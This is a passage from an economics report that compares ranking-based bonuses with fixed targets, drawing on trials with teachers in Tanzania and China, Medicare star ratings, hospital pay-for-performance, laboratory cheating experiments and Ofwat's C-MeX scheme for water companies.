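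The Levels scheme was not purely absolute either. Twaweza set aside a fixed sum for each skill and divided it among all the passes. If the sum was $1,000, each pass would be worth $4 if 250 pupils passed and $2.50 if 400 did. The payment for a pass therefore depended on how many other pupils passed, although the standard for passing was fixed. A single school had only about 1.6% of the pupils in the scheme, so a teacher could hardly affect the payment per pass. The funder got one of the main attractions of a tournament, a known total cost, which an easier test would not have raised. The trial therefore supports giving people fixed targets, but it did not test a fixed payment for reaching them.

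It is harder to say how much of the gain was learning. Less than half of the Levels effect on the paid test, and about a third of the tournament effect, also appeared on the unpaid test. The researchers think pupils tried harder on the test that counted. They consider cheating unlikely because outside teams ran the paid test and used ten versions of it. Attendance at the paid test also rose, by 5 percentage points in Levels schools and 3 in tournament schools. Allowing for the extra pupils being unusually strong or weak, the researchers put the plausible effect on mathematics between −0.02 and 0.32 for Levels and between 0.01 and 0.17 for the tournament, so the two ranges overlap a great deal.

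The researchers could not say with confidence what teachers had done differently. Absence from school did not change, and classroom observers saw only small and uncertain signs of more teaching. Two years is also a short time for people to learn how to game a bonus.

### What to rank: a trial in western China

A trial in China at first seems to contradict the Tanzanian result, but it asked a different question. Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016), in *Pay by Design*, worked with the sixth-grade mathematics teachers of 216 rural primary schools in poor counties of Shaanxi and Gansu provinces. They randomly assigned 52 schools to a control group and the rest to one of three bonus schemes. All three were tournaments. They differed only in the figure by which the organisers ranked the teachers:

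- the average score of the class at the end of the year (54 schools)
- the average gain of the class over the year (56 schools)
- the average percentile of the pupils among others with similar starting scores, which is pay-for-percentile (54 schools)

The payment formula was the same in every scheme. An earlier draft, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2015), gives it as

bonus = top reward − (99 − percentile rank) × reward per rank

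In half of the bonus schools, the top reward was 3,500 yuan, about a month's salary, and each percentile was worth 35 yuan. In the other half, both amounts were doubled. Because the bonus rose in equal steps, every teacher could gain by moving up a little, unlike in a contest where only the winner earns a prize.

Pay-for-percentile raised pupils' scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, with gains for both weak and strong pupils. Teachers in this scheme covered more material and more advanced topics. The other two tournaments, which ranked teachers by class average and by gains, had no significant effect. The class-average result fits the model's prediction that contests motivate people poorly when some start well ahead, since that ranking made no allowance for the pupils a teacher began with. The ranking by gains did make some allowance, so a head start can't be the whole explanation. Teachers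 in both of these schemes focused on the pupils whose marks they thought they could raise most, while pay-for-percentile teachers did not.

Given this trial, a buyer who has already decided to rank has good reason to choose the comparison groups carefully. The trial cannot show whether ranking works better than a fixed standard, because no school had one. The scheme the researchers call "levels" was a ranking by average score, quite unlike the proficiency levels in Tanzania.

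The two drafts put different weight on the size of the bonus. The 2015 draft, marked as preliminary, reported signs that pay-for-percentile worked only when the rewards were large. The 2016 draft stressed that doubling the rewards had no significant effect across the schemes combined. Both can be true, since a bonus tied to a poor measure may do nothing at either size. Loyalka and colleagues did not design the trial to be large enough to settle how reward size and ranking method interact.

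Results elsewhere also vary. In their review of earlier work, Mbiti and colleagues report that pay-for-percentile improved learning in Rwanda but had almost no average effect in Uganda, where only schools with textbooks gained. They also cite an analysis of many American programmes in which tournaments outperformed other designs. It compares different programmes in different places, so it is weaker evidence on this point than a trial that assigns both schemes at random.

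### Fruit pickers who knew their rivals

The Tanzanian and Chinese teachers competed mainly against strangers. In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005), Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul studied fruit pickers on a British farm who competed against the colleagues beside them. The farm at first paid each picker according to how much they picked compared with the field's average that day. Partway through the season, the managers switched to piece rates, a set payment per kilogram regardless of how much others picked.

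Suppose, for example, that ten people each pick 5 kilograms an hour and earn £5 an hour. If one of them doubles her output under the relative scheme, the average rises to 5.5 kilograms, her pay rises to £9.09 and everyone else's falls to £4.55. If all ten double their output, they each earn £5 again despite picking twice as much. Under a piece rate of £1 per kilogram, each would earn £10.

The average picker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates. The researchers conclude that pickers had held back under the relative scheme to avoid cutting one another's pay. They held back more when they worked alongside friends, and they did so only where they could see each other's work. The need for visibility counts against pure kindness as the motive, because a kind worker would also hold back unseen. Their restraint looks more like a tacit agreement that the pickers could enforce.

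All the pickers changed schemes at the same point in the season, so growing skill or better fruit could account for part of the rise. Neither would easily explain why friendship and visibility mattered. The relative scheme paid pickers by their distance from the average. In the two-supplier model, this keeps up effort even when one side is far ahead, but it didn't help once the pickers cooperated. A buyer with a handful of suppliers who meet regularly has more reason to worry about such cooperation than a programme that ranks thousands of teachers across a country.

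### Medicare Advantage gives up its fixed thresholds

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the traditional American public insurance for older people, and they cover more than 35 million members. CMS rates each plan from one to five stars, based on dozens of measures such as the share of members who have had a cancer screening. A plan needs four stars to earn the larger bonus payments. Mintz's *CMS Call Letter* explains that for 2016, plans with at least four stars could bid against a local benchmark with 5% added. CMS could also end the contract of an insurer that stayed below three stars for three consecutive years.

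Since the 2011 ratings, CMS had published in advance the score a plan needed for four stars on some measures. By 2015, such thresholds covered 22 of the 33 measures for medical coverage and 5 of the 13 for drug coverage. A plan above the threshold got at least four stars, but whether it got a fifth depended on other plans' results.

For most of the other measures, CMS used a clustering method, which puts the cut points at natural gaps in the scores. If this method sorted the five suppliers from earlier, with 62, 70, 71, 78 and 90 points, into four groups, it would keep 70 and 71 together, while a plain ranking would separate them. Clustering is still comparative, since every plan's score affects where the gaps fall, but unlike a forced distribution it does not fix how many plans get each grade.

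CMS dropped the preset thresholds for the 2016 ratings. Its best-known argument, reported in *CMS Intends to End Four-Star Thresholds, Start CMR Measure in '16* (Gutman, 2014), was that plans improved more where they had no published target. An average of 51% of contracts had improved significantly on nine medical measures without thresholds, compared with 28% on twenty measures with them. The gap was wider for drug coverage, at 63% without thresholds and 24% with them, though each of these two figures is based on only five measures.

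This fits the model, in which plans put little effort into a measure when they already pass the mark easily. But CMS had not assigned the thresholds at random, and the two groups of measures probably did not have equal room to improve. CMS acknowledged that the measures with thresholds tended to be older. If plans already screen 90% of the members who need a test, they can gain at most 10 percentage points, while a newer measure may start much lower and rise quickly as plans learn to record what they do. CMS answered that some of the measures without thresholds had also been in use for at least five years, including whether members take their prescribed medicines. That weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the figures are simple averages that are not adjusted for starting levels. Improvement is also easier to detect statistically on a measure that covers many patients. The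 comparison is consistent with CMS's view that thresholds held plans back, but it is far from proof.

The agency had other reasons for the change. With a threshold of 80%, a plan that scores 79.4% gets three stars and one that scores 80.1% gets four, although they hardly differ. This can happen with any cut point, but clustering makes it less likely by putting cut points in gaps between scores. Every plan can also fall on the same side of a fixed threshold. CMS estimated that the change would leave the overall ratings of 83% of contracts the same, raise 7% by half a star and lower 10% by half a star.

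Insurers mostly wanted to know their targets. Christie Teigland, a statistician at the health data firm Inovalon, agreed with the agency's case against thresholds but told Gutman that without them "it's hard for plans to know how to get an 'A.'" As a compromise, CMS had suggested announcing benchmarks in advance and raising them by an expected rate of improvement. Plans would have had a known target that did not grow steadily easier, but CMS might have guessed the rate wrongly. CMS had also suggested removing the thresholds in two stages, but it removed them all at once. Its *Medicare 2016 Part C & D Star Rating Technical Notes* (2015) list the removal among the changes for that year.

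The cut points still move with the industry. CMS's draft for the 2027 ratings made about half of them harder to reach, left a third unchanged and made 17% easier, according to an analysis by the consultancy Newton Smith Group that Healthcare Dive reported. The cut points for colorectal cancer screening rose by between 4 and 11 points. An analyst at Leerink Partners calculated that if UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, repeated its previous year's results, the draft would lower its biggest contract from 4.5 stars to 4.

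Some of the upward movement may come from better records rather than better care. Melissa Newton Smith, who founded the consultancy, said that plans were investing more in data collection and that insurers without good data were struggling to keep up. She also found it odd that the cut points for patient experience had barely moved, although other surveys pointed to growing dissatisfaction.

Half a star can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to an insurer, Healthcare Dive reports. The share of Humana's members in plans with four or more stars fell from 94% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, which cost the company an estimated $1 billion or more. Insurers complain that the targets change every year, that the system is too complex and that it includes unnecessary measures. The last complaint reached the courts, and in May 2026 a judge ruled that CMS had used unlawful measures in rating Clover Health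 and made the agency recalculate the company's stars. CMS appealed, and Newton Smith says the agency has used the disputed method again for 2027. The case concerns which measures count, so it would not by itself stop the cut points from moving.

Critics outside the industry doubt that the stars improve plans, citing research that found no gain in quality. Yet the programme paid at least $12.7 billion in bonuses in 2025, according to an estimate by KFF, a health policy research group. If the critics are right, replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones has changed who gets the money more than how well plans serve their members.

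In the same year that CMS dropped these thresholds, it made the opposite change to its dialysis star ratings, replacing a forced distribution with the frozen baseline described earlier.

### Hospitals whose rules changed midway

Two schemes first paid hospitals bonuses based on their rank and later added fixed targets or switched to them. The American one was a joint project of CMS and Premier, an alliance of hospitals, and ran from 2003 to 2009. It scored hospitals mostly on whether they gave recommended treatments, such as aspirin after a heart attack. For the first three years, the top 10% of hospitals for each condition earned a 2% bonus on their Medicare payments for that condition, and the next 10% earned 1%. From the fourth year, hospitals could also earn money by improving a lot or by beating the median score from two years earlier, which they knew in advance.

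The new rules should have helped weak hospitals most, since few of them had any hope of reaching the top fifth. Andrew Ryan, Jan Blustein and Lawrence Casalino looked for this effect in *Medicare's Flagship Test of Pay-for-Performance Did Not Spur More Rapid Quality Improvement among Low-Performing Hospitals* (2012) and did not find it. In *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (2012), Ashish Jha and colleagues compared 252 hospitals in the scheme with more than 3,000 outside it over six years and found no difference in death rates.

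The English scheme, Advancing Quality, copied much of the American design and began in October 2008 at all 24 acute hospitals in the north-west. In its first year the top quarter of hospitals earned a 4% bonus and the next quarter 2%. For the following six months hospitals could also earn money by beating the first year's median or by improving. After that, the health service withheld part of the income of any hospital that didn't reach fixed thresholds.

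In *Reduced Mortality with Hospital Pay for Performance in England* (2012), Matt Sutton and colleagues studied deaths from pneumonia, heart failure and heart attack over the scheme's first 18 months. After allowing for trends in the rest of England and for other conditions, they estimated that the scheme had cut the death rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about 890 deaths. The larger bonuses may explain why England did better than the United States. The larger share of winners may also explain it, since half of the English hospitals could win and only a fifth of the American ones could. In the two-supplier model, too, a prize for the top half draws more effort than the same prize for a small elite. But staff from the English hospitals also met regularly to share what they had learned, which rivals in a tournament don't usually do, and those meetings may have mattered as much as the bonuses.

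*Long-Term Effect of Hospital Pay for Performance on Mortality in England* (2014), by Søren Rud Kristensen and colleagues, followed the hospitals for 42 months and found that the advantage had shrunk to 0.1 points and was no longer significant.

The north-west's advantage faded after penalties for missing a threshold replaced bonuses for rank, but the switch may not have been the cause. Deaths from the three conditions kept falling in the north-west. They fell by 0.7 points more elsewhere, so hospitals in other regions may have caught up, perhaps by adopting the same practices or in response to incentives of their own. Deaths from conditions outside the scheme also fell more in the north-west than elsewhere. If doctors there had begun to treat all their patients better, using those conditions as a baseline would understate what the scheme achieved. The early gain could also have been partly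 luck. With only one region, one change of rules and several other changes in the same years, we cannot use the death rates to separate the effect of bonuses for rank from that of the thresholds.

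## Does ranking cause more gaming than a fixed target?

A higher score can come from better work or from gaming, and researchers could rarely tell which in the trials described so far. In laboratory experiments they can, because they know the true result as well as the reported one. These experiments show no consistent difference in gaming between rankings and fixed targets. The amount of gaming depends on how close a supplier is to the cutoff, what it thinks its rivals are doing and how easily it can inflate its score.

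Adding gaming to the two-supplier model helps to separate these influences. Suppose a supplier can raise its score by real work, r, or by gaming, m:

score = r + m + noise

cost = ½r² + ½km²

The number k sets the price of gaming relative to work. With k = 2, gaming costs twice as much as the same amount of work. If one more point is worth v to the supplier, it adds points of each kind until the last one costs v, so

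r = v and m = v/k

In the equal contest for a prize of 100, a point was worth 5.64, so with k = 2 each supplier does 5.64 points of real work and adds 2.82 points of gaming. The gaming raises both scores equally, so neither supplier gains a place, yet each has spent about 8 on gaming on top of 16 on work. Under the best pass mark, a point was worth 7.98, so each supplier does 7.98 points of real work and 3.99 of gaming.

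In both cases, a third of the points come from gaming. A stronger incentive of either kind increases work and gaming in the same proportion. In this model, the choice between a ranking and a fixed standard affects gaming's share of the points only if it changes how hard gaming is, how easily the buyer can see it, or whom it helps and harms.

### Just below the line

In the model, suppliers choose before they know their luck, but misreporting usually happens after a supplier knows its true result. Suppose the five suppliers with true scores of 62, 70, 71, 78 and 90 face a pass mark of 75 and a prize of 100 for passing. With k = 2, the cost of gaming is the square of the points added. The supplier on 71 needs 4 points, which cost 16, and the supplier on 70 needs 5, which cost 25, so both game. The supplier on 62 would have to spend 169 to win 100, so it stays honest. The two that already pass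 have no reason to game. The number of passes doubles from two to four, and both new passes have reported scores of exactly 75.

Now suppose the buyer gives the prize to the top two. The supplier on 71 has to overtake the one on 78 but probably doesn't know its rival's score or whether the rival is inflating it, so it might pay for 8 extra points and still come third.

Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, compared ranking, a fixed target and payment per unit. They gave 158 business and economics students at a Canadian university seven one-minute rounds of making words from jumbled letters. One group earned $0.40 a word. A second earned $3.60 for each round in which they made at least nine words, a level about 15% had reached in an earlier test. A third earned $3.60 for each round in which they placed at or above the 85th percentile of their session.

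Another participant checked each person's words, but people could overrule the checker before reporting their totals and putting their unnamed workbooks into a sealed box. Everyone had received a different set of letters in the final practice round, so the researchers could match workbooks to reports without learning anyone's identity.

| | Per word | Fixed target | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
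| Correct words per person | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Falsely claimed words per person | 1.52 | 4.34 | 1.58 |
| People who overruled a correct check in their own favour | 25% | 46% | 26% |

Real output hardly differed between the groups, but people with a fixed target claimed more than two and a half times as many false words as either of the other groups. Those closest to the target of nine words were the most likely to cheat, and each word closer multiplied the odds of a false claim by about four. This is what one would expect if guilt grows with the size of the lie while the bonus stays the same.

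Cadsby and colleagues had tentatively expected less cheating in the tournament, because cheating there takes the bonus from a fellow student, while cheating with a fixed target takes it from the researchers' budget. Tournament players also did not know how many words they needed, but the researchers thought the effect of this uncertainty was hard to predict. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Both could matter to a buyer who ranks suppliers. If the cutoff hardly moves from year to year, suppliers have a good idea of how much to inflate their results, and companies may feel less loyalty to their rivals than classmates do.

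The evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table. Each scheme had only one session, so anything unusual about a session would look like an effect of the scheme. About a quarter of the false words in the target group could not have earned anyone money. Without them, the target group claimed 0.50 false words per round in which cheating could pay, compared with 0.20 in the tournament group, and the statistical support for that difference was borderline. In the per-word group, one person made 38 of the 79 false claims. Nobody faced an audit, and a buyer who checked results just above a pass mark might discourage the small lies that were so common here.

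The Tanzanian teachers are a counterexample, because their pupils' scores did not bunch around the fixed levels. But outside teams ran that test, whereas students in the Canadian experiment reported their own results. The risk of gaming just below a fixed target is therefore greatest when results are self-reported.

### When a rival might be cheating

Ranking hides score inflation common to all suppliers, whereas under a pass mark the buyer sees more of them pass. In the model, a buyer who ignores gaming sets the mark at 7.98 and expects half the suppliers to pass, but with gaming at k = 2, about 69% do. The buyer still can't tell whether suppliers gamed the metric or improved, but has a reason to investigate.

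A ranking hurts an honest supplier as soon as a rival games it, while a pass mark does so only if the buyer adjusts the mark to the gamed scores. If one of two equal suppliers refuses to game a ranking and the other doesn't, the honest one's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 35%. Under an unchanged pass mark, its chance of passing stays the same. But if the buyer responds to the extra passes by raising the mark from 7.98 to 12, which brings the pass rate among gaming suppliers back to half, an honest supplier is then so far below the mark that its best choice is to do almost no extra work, and its chance of passing falls to about 1%.

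*Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty* (Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) studied how people behave when rivals can lie. The researchers gave 119 people at the University of Queensland sheets of 20 number grids and five minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10. Only ten of the grids had a solution. Participants put their sheets in a box and then reported how many grids they had solved. In one task they earned $1 for every grid they reported. In another they earned $2 a grid if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, and nothing otherwise.

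The share of people who lied rose from 45% under payment per grid to 63% in the tournament, and the average overstatement rose from 3.3 grids to 4.2. The half of participants who did the tournament first also lied more when they were later paid per grid, so dishonest habits formed in a contest may continue after it ends. The tournament also lowered real output. In people's first task, the most common number of grids solved was four under payment per grid and two in the tournament.

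The fall in output contradicts the simple model, which assumes that work and gaming take separate effort and that a stronger incentive increases both. In the laboratory, someone who had decided to report 15 solved grids gained nothing by solving one more, so gaming became a quicker substitute for work. Faravelli and colleagues suggest that honest players may also have given up because they expected their opponents to lie. A buyer who relies on self-reported scores may therefore lose real work as well as accurate information.

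In a final task, participants chose how they would earn their money. About a third chose the tournament, including 40% of those who had lied in both earlier tasks and 24% of those who had never lied. Output no longer differed between the schemes, because a few honest people who chose to compete worked much harder than they had when required to compete. That finding is fragile because it depends on so few people. Since the repeat liars chose the tournament more often, a buyer who invites suppliers to enter a ranking voluntarily may attract those who find gaming easy.

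People may lie in tournaments to win or to avoid losing to a liar, and the first two experiments don't separate these motives. *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating* (Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval, 2021) did so with 356 people in Lyon. Each participant had a partner and rolled a die in private 24 times. The die had three equally likely colours, worth 0, 1 and 2 points, so an honest player would average about 1 point a roll. Some players earned €0.18 a point. Others competed with their partner, and the one who reported more points earned €0.36 a point while the other earned nothing. In a third version, only one player could lie because a computer reported the other's rolls, and both players knew this. The table gives the average points per roll that players reported when they were free to lie.

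| | Saw partner's reports only at the end | Saw partner's reports after every roll |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per point | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Tournament, both could lie | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Tournament, one could lie | 1.32 | 1.32 |

People lied most in tournaments where both players could lie. More than a quarter of tournament players who got no feedback until the end claimed the best colour on all 24 rolls, compared with about 5% of those paid per point. When the opponent could not lie, tournament players' reports were close to those of people paid per point, even though the winner's prize was the same as when both could lie. The prize alone therefore does not explain the extra lying, which Benistant and colleagues attribute mainly to the fear of losing an unfair contest.

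In the model, a cheating rival gives a supplier no extra financial reason to cheat. A supplier who falls behind gains slightly less from another point, because the contest is less even. The rival's cheating probably lowers k, the cost of gaming, by making a lie feel more excusable. If so, a buyer can reduce gaming without changing the prize by convincing suppliers that their rivals' figures are honest.

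Paying people a fixed amount per point did not stop dishonesty from spreading. They lied more when they saw their partner's reports after every roll, although the partner's score could not affect their pay. This may have been because they initially underestimated how often others would claim the best colour. In a follow-up with 102 people, those paid per point made this mistake, while those in the tournament guessed fairly accurately. Publishing suppliers' self-reported scores could therefore spread gaming under an absolute rating too.

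There are reasons to be cautious about these results. In an analysis that adjusted for players' sex, age and attitude to risk, the two kinds of tournament differed clearly only among players who saw no reports until the end. In the follow-up, players again reported more in the tournament (1.55) than under payment per point (1.46), but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers had asked these players to guess other people's reports before every roll, which may have encouraged those paid per point to lie.

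Much seems to depend on such details. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 designs, about 400 to each. Every design had one version with competition and one without. Cheating or deception was measured in 23 of the designs, and most of the others measured gifts to charity or generosity to other players.

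Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 standard deviations in the analysis that treated all the designs alike. At that size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In the same analysis, four of the experiments gave strong evidence of harm and one gave strong evidence of a benefit. The true effect varied across designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect, so a team running a new experiment of this kind could reasonably expect anything from a sizeable harm to a moderate benefit.

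The organisers could explain only about 6% of this variation using the kind of behaviour measured, whether money depended on the contest and whether bad behaviour helped people win. The half of the designs that other teams had rated as better showed no clear effect of competition. Huber and colleagues also note that the participants competed online against strangers, so the project is weak evidence about how a few suppliers who have known each other for years would behave.

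The project and the experiments in Queensland and Lyon compared competition with no competition or with payment per unit. Only the Canadian study had a fixed target that people either reached or missed, and it found more cheating with the target than in the tournament. That one small experiment is therefore the only direct evidence for a buyer choosing between a ranking and a pass mark. The other studies mainly support checking the data, whichever the buyer chooses.

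### Harming the other suppliers

Under a fixed standard, a supplier gains nothing when a rival's score falls. When two suppliers are ranked against each other, taking a point from the rival helps a supplier as much as adding a point to its own score. If each supplier can do either, and harming the rival takes four times as much effort as honest work for the same number of points, each will take 5.64 ÷ 4, or 1.41 points, from the other. The two losses cancel out in the ranking, and the buyer gets worse service from both.

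The motive to sabotage rivals weakens in larger groups. Taking a point from one rival helps only against that rival, so with four equal suppliers it is worth a third as much as adding a point to one's own score, which helps against all three. With 101 suppliers, it is worth a hundredth as much. A teacher in a national tournament has almost nothing to gain from spoiling a colleague's lessons, but one of three caterers bidding for the same contract might gain a good deal from a complaint about a rival.

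Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues tested this in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), an experiment in which people prepared envelopes and rated one another's work. According to Faravelli and colleagues' summary, people produced less in the tournament than when paid per unit, because the possibility of sabotage more than cancelled the incentive to work. Sabotage was easy because the contestants judged each other. A buyer can remove much of this opportunity by not letting suppliers score each other.

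People may also be more reluctant to harm others than to exaggerate their own results. Faravelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Mary Rigdon and Alexander D'Esterre in which participants were more willing to inflate their own result than to mark down an opponent's. They add that outside the laboratory, people may have few opportunities to harm a rival but commonly have opportunities to exaggerate.

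Rivalry between ranked suppliers can also help a buyer detect cheating, because a supplier that loses places to a cheating rival has a good reason to collect evidence and report it. It lacks that reason under a fixed standard. The buyer then has to distinguish real evidence from malicious complaints.

### A new test every year

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011), which set out the tournament for teachers described earlier, makes the best argument that ranking reduces gaming. A fixed standard needs a constant scale. For 75 points to mean the same thing each year, examiners have to link each new test to the old one, usually by repeating some questions and keeping the format. Teachers can then prepare pupils for those questions and that format.

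Barlevy and Neal describe this preparation in American schools. In two districts, teachers stopped asking pupils to write and had them look for mistakes in prepared passages instead. Some teachers in Arizona set mathematical story problems only in the format of a particular standardized test. Such exercises can raise scores on the expected test without making children good writers or mathematicians.

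A ranking depends only on who did better on the day, so it needs no constant scale and the education authority can write a completely new test every year. In the model, this makes gaming harder, which means a higher k. If k rises from 2 to 8, gaming falls from 2.82 points to 0.71, while real work stays at 5.64. In the slides for a 2011 talk, *Two for the Price of One?*, Neal also recommends that examiners use only new questions, vary the format and limit multiple-choice questions, which lead teachers to spend lesson time teaching when to guess.

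Ranking also removes the rater's temptation to lower the standard, because an easier test doesn't increase the number of winners. Many American states had to report how many pupils reached a proficiency standard, and Barlevy and Neal cite research suggesting that political pressure weakened the standard in several of them. A state could make the test easier, or introduce a new test and link it to the old scale in a way that made the standard easier to reach.

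The advantage is real only if the authority changes the test. CMS, for example, changes its cut points for nursing homes every month, but that doesn't by itself make the inspection harder to prepare for. Suppliers ranked on the same published measures every year have the same chance to prepare as suppliers held to a fixed pass mark.

A rater with a fixed standard can also vary its tests to some extent. A driving examiner can choose a different route for each learner without changing what counts as safe driving, and the fixed-level scheme in Tanzania used ten versions of its test. This works well for simple skills such as subtraction, because examiners can easily write new questions of the same difficulty. The case for ranking is stronger for complex work, where nobody can be sure that this year's test is as hard as last year's.

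Renewal can also add individual luck, because an unfamiliar test may happen to suit some suppliers better than others. As with the unequal chicks, extra luck with a standard deviation of 5 points would cut real work by over a quarter, from 5.64 to 3.99. With k = 8, gaming would be only 0.50 points. A bigger prize could restore the work, but would also increase gaming somewhat.

A ranking on a new test every year also doesn't show whether the whole group is improving. Barlevy and Neal accept this and propose a second test, with a constant scale and no rewards attached, to track progress over time. Neal argues that authorities who use one test both to set rewards and to track progress will fail at both. The low stakes protect the second test from coaching, but pupils may also take it less seriously, as may have happened in Tanzania, so it may underestimate what they know.

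Barlevy and Neal also say that their scheme does nothing to prevent outright cheating. A teacher could still change pupils' answers on a new test, even though practising last year's questions would no longer help. The trials of pay-for-percentile don't establish how much using a new test each year helps. Pay-for-percentile outperformed two simpler tournaments in the Chinese trial, but all three schemes would have allowed a new test every year. To measure the effect directly, a trial would have to compare a ranking on a familiar test with a ranking on a new one.

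### Work that the rating leaves out

A supplier can neglect something important without faking anything. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation for why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their workers would respond to bonuses. It argues that most jobs include several tasks, and the employer may be able to measure only some of them. If the employer rewards a measured task, workers give up part of that reward when they spend time on the others.

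Consider a caterer that divides its time between prompt delivery, which the buyer can measure, and good cooking, which the buyer cannot. For a flat fee the caterer is willing to work 10 hours a week, and its cost of working a different number is

cost = ½ × (total hours − 10)²

The caterer has no preference about how it divides its hours, so it follows the buyer's wishes and spends 5 on cooking and 5 on delivery. Now the buyer adds a bonus of 2 for each hour's worth of prompt delivery. The caterer raises its total to 12 hours, where the burden of one more hour would equal the bonus, and spends all 12 on delivery because cooking earns nothing. If the meals' value is the cooking hours multiplied by the delivery hours, it falls from 25 to zero, even though the caterer is working a fifth more and has not cheated.

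The result is this extreme because an hour of driving and an hour of cooking are perfect substitutes for the caterer. If it tired of driving and enjoyed some cooking, it would still do both, and a small bonus would do less harm. But whenever the tasks compete for time, a bonus for the measured task draws time away from the unmeasured one, and a larger bonus does more damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to offer no bonus for the measured task if the unmeasured one matters enough.

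Rankings and fixed standards can both lead people to neglect unmeasured work, since both reward only what they measure. A caterer that has safely met a modest standard for punctuality gains nothing from being even faster and can turn to the food, whereas in a close ranking every further minute saved might move it up a place. A low pass mark is therefore safer for a measured task when the unmeasured ones matter more. A demanding pass mark that is just within reach could distort the work as badly as a ranking.

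Incentives do not always lead teachers to neglect other subjects. Science scores did not fall in the Tanzanian schools, perhaps because better reading also helps in science. Barlevy and Neal worry more about qualities that tests rarely cover, such as creativity and curiosity, and see pay-for-percentile as only one part of how schools should manage teachers.

### Easy patients and lenient inspectors

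Hospitals can improve their results by choosing easier patients. New York State publishes death rates for heart surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, an overview of research on such reports, describes a survey that asked surgeons in the state to compare two patients with the same risk. One needed coronary bypass surgery, for which the state published results, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, for which it did not. Two-thirds of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient.

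The survey records what surgeons said they would do, but several studies of actual treatment are consistent with it. They found that high-risk patients had fewer operations or other procedures to restore blood flow to the heart in states that required public reports. Gaming is only part of the explanation, because some very ill patients may be better off without surgery, and a surgeon who used to operate too readily might be right to stop. The lower numbers could therefore reflect better judgement, worse access or both.

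A surgeon could gain from refusing risky patients under either kind of rating, because fewer deaths improve a rank and also help meet a fixed maximum death rate. The-size of that gain depends on how fully the rating adjusts for risk. If the rater compares each patient only with others who were equally ill, as pay-for-percentile does with pupils, treating easy patients brings no advantage. A fixed standard can do the same by setting a separate expected death rate for each level of risk. Under either system, surgeons will still avoid patients whose risk they can see but the rating doesn't account for.

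Competition can lead to gaming even when the standard is fixed. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and each car passes or fails regardless of how other cars do. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The researchers conclude that competition pushed stations to be illegally lenient.

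The comparison between stations was not randomised, and busy areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But stations lose customers when they fail their cars, which is a plausible motive for leniency. Nobody had ranked the cars or the stations. The stations were competing for customers, and an easy pass helped attract them. A buyer who sets a fixed standard but lets each supplier choose and pay its own auditor creates the same pressure.

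## What have customer satisfaction scores and online ratings shown?

Customers can also rate suppliers. They know how a supplier treated them, but the supplier can often influence them before they answer, and their answers may reflect the price or recent news as much as the service. The water industry in England and Wales is a useful case because an outside agency surveys customers and the regulator has publicly debated whether to compare companies with each other or hold them to fixed targets.

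### How C-MeX works

Households in England and Wales can't choose their water company. Ofwat, the economic regulator, tries to make up for the missing competition by comparing the 17 largest companies with one another, much as in Shleifer's yardstick competition. From 2010, its service incentive mechanism scored them on satisfaction surveys and the number of complaints they received, according to Ofwat's *Measures of experience*. In April 2020 Ofwat replaced that scheme with the customer measure of experience (C-MeX), which depends almost entirely on surveys.

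A research agency appointed by Ofwat carries out two surveys every month. One covers a random sample of customers who have recently contacted their company, and the other covers a random sample of the public. From 2020 to 2025 each survey counted for half of the score, which is out of 100. Ofwat's *Consultation on the measures of experience performance commitments at PR24* (2023) explains that half of the interviews in the contact survey were about operational problems and half were about bills or general enquiries, so that billing calls would not dominate the sample. Ofwat reported that in 2021/22 the agency surveyed people by telephone, online and face to face.

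Ofwat then rewarded or charged each company according to its distance from the median, the score of the company in the middle:

reward = 6% × (score − median) ÷ (highest score − median)

penalty = 12% × (median − score) ÷ (median − lowest score)

Both percentages are of the company's allowed retail revenue, the income Ofwat lets it collect for services such as billing and answering calls. Ofwat makes the payment by changing what the company may charge, so a high score slightly raises bills and a low score slightly lowers them.

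*C-Mex costs Thames dear* (Grimwood, 2021) lists the 17 results for 2020/21, the first year with money at stake. These are five of them.

| Rank | Company | Score | Payment (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Portsmouth Water | 86.22 | +0.283 |
| 2 | Wessex Water | 86.09 | +2.022 |
| 9 | Severn Trent Water | 82.35 | 0 |
| 16 | Southern Water | 74.64 | −4.906 |
| 17 | Thames Water | 72.92 | −16.659 |

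Rewards totalled £11.1 million and penalties £24.4 million. Thames Water's penalty of almost £16.7 million made up about two-thirds of all penalties. As the lowest scorer, it lost the full 12% of its allowed retail revenue, which implies that this revenue was about £139 million.

Under the formula, Thames had little reason to improve slightly. With one more point, it would still have come last and paid the same penalty. That point would also have raised Southern's penalty from £4.9 million to about £5.5 million, although nothing at Southern had changed, because the gap between the median and the lowest score would have shrunk. With three more points, Thames would have overtaken Southern and saved about £2.8 million.

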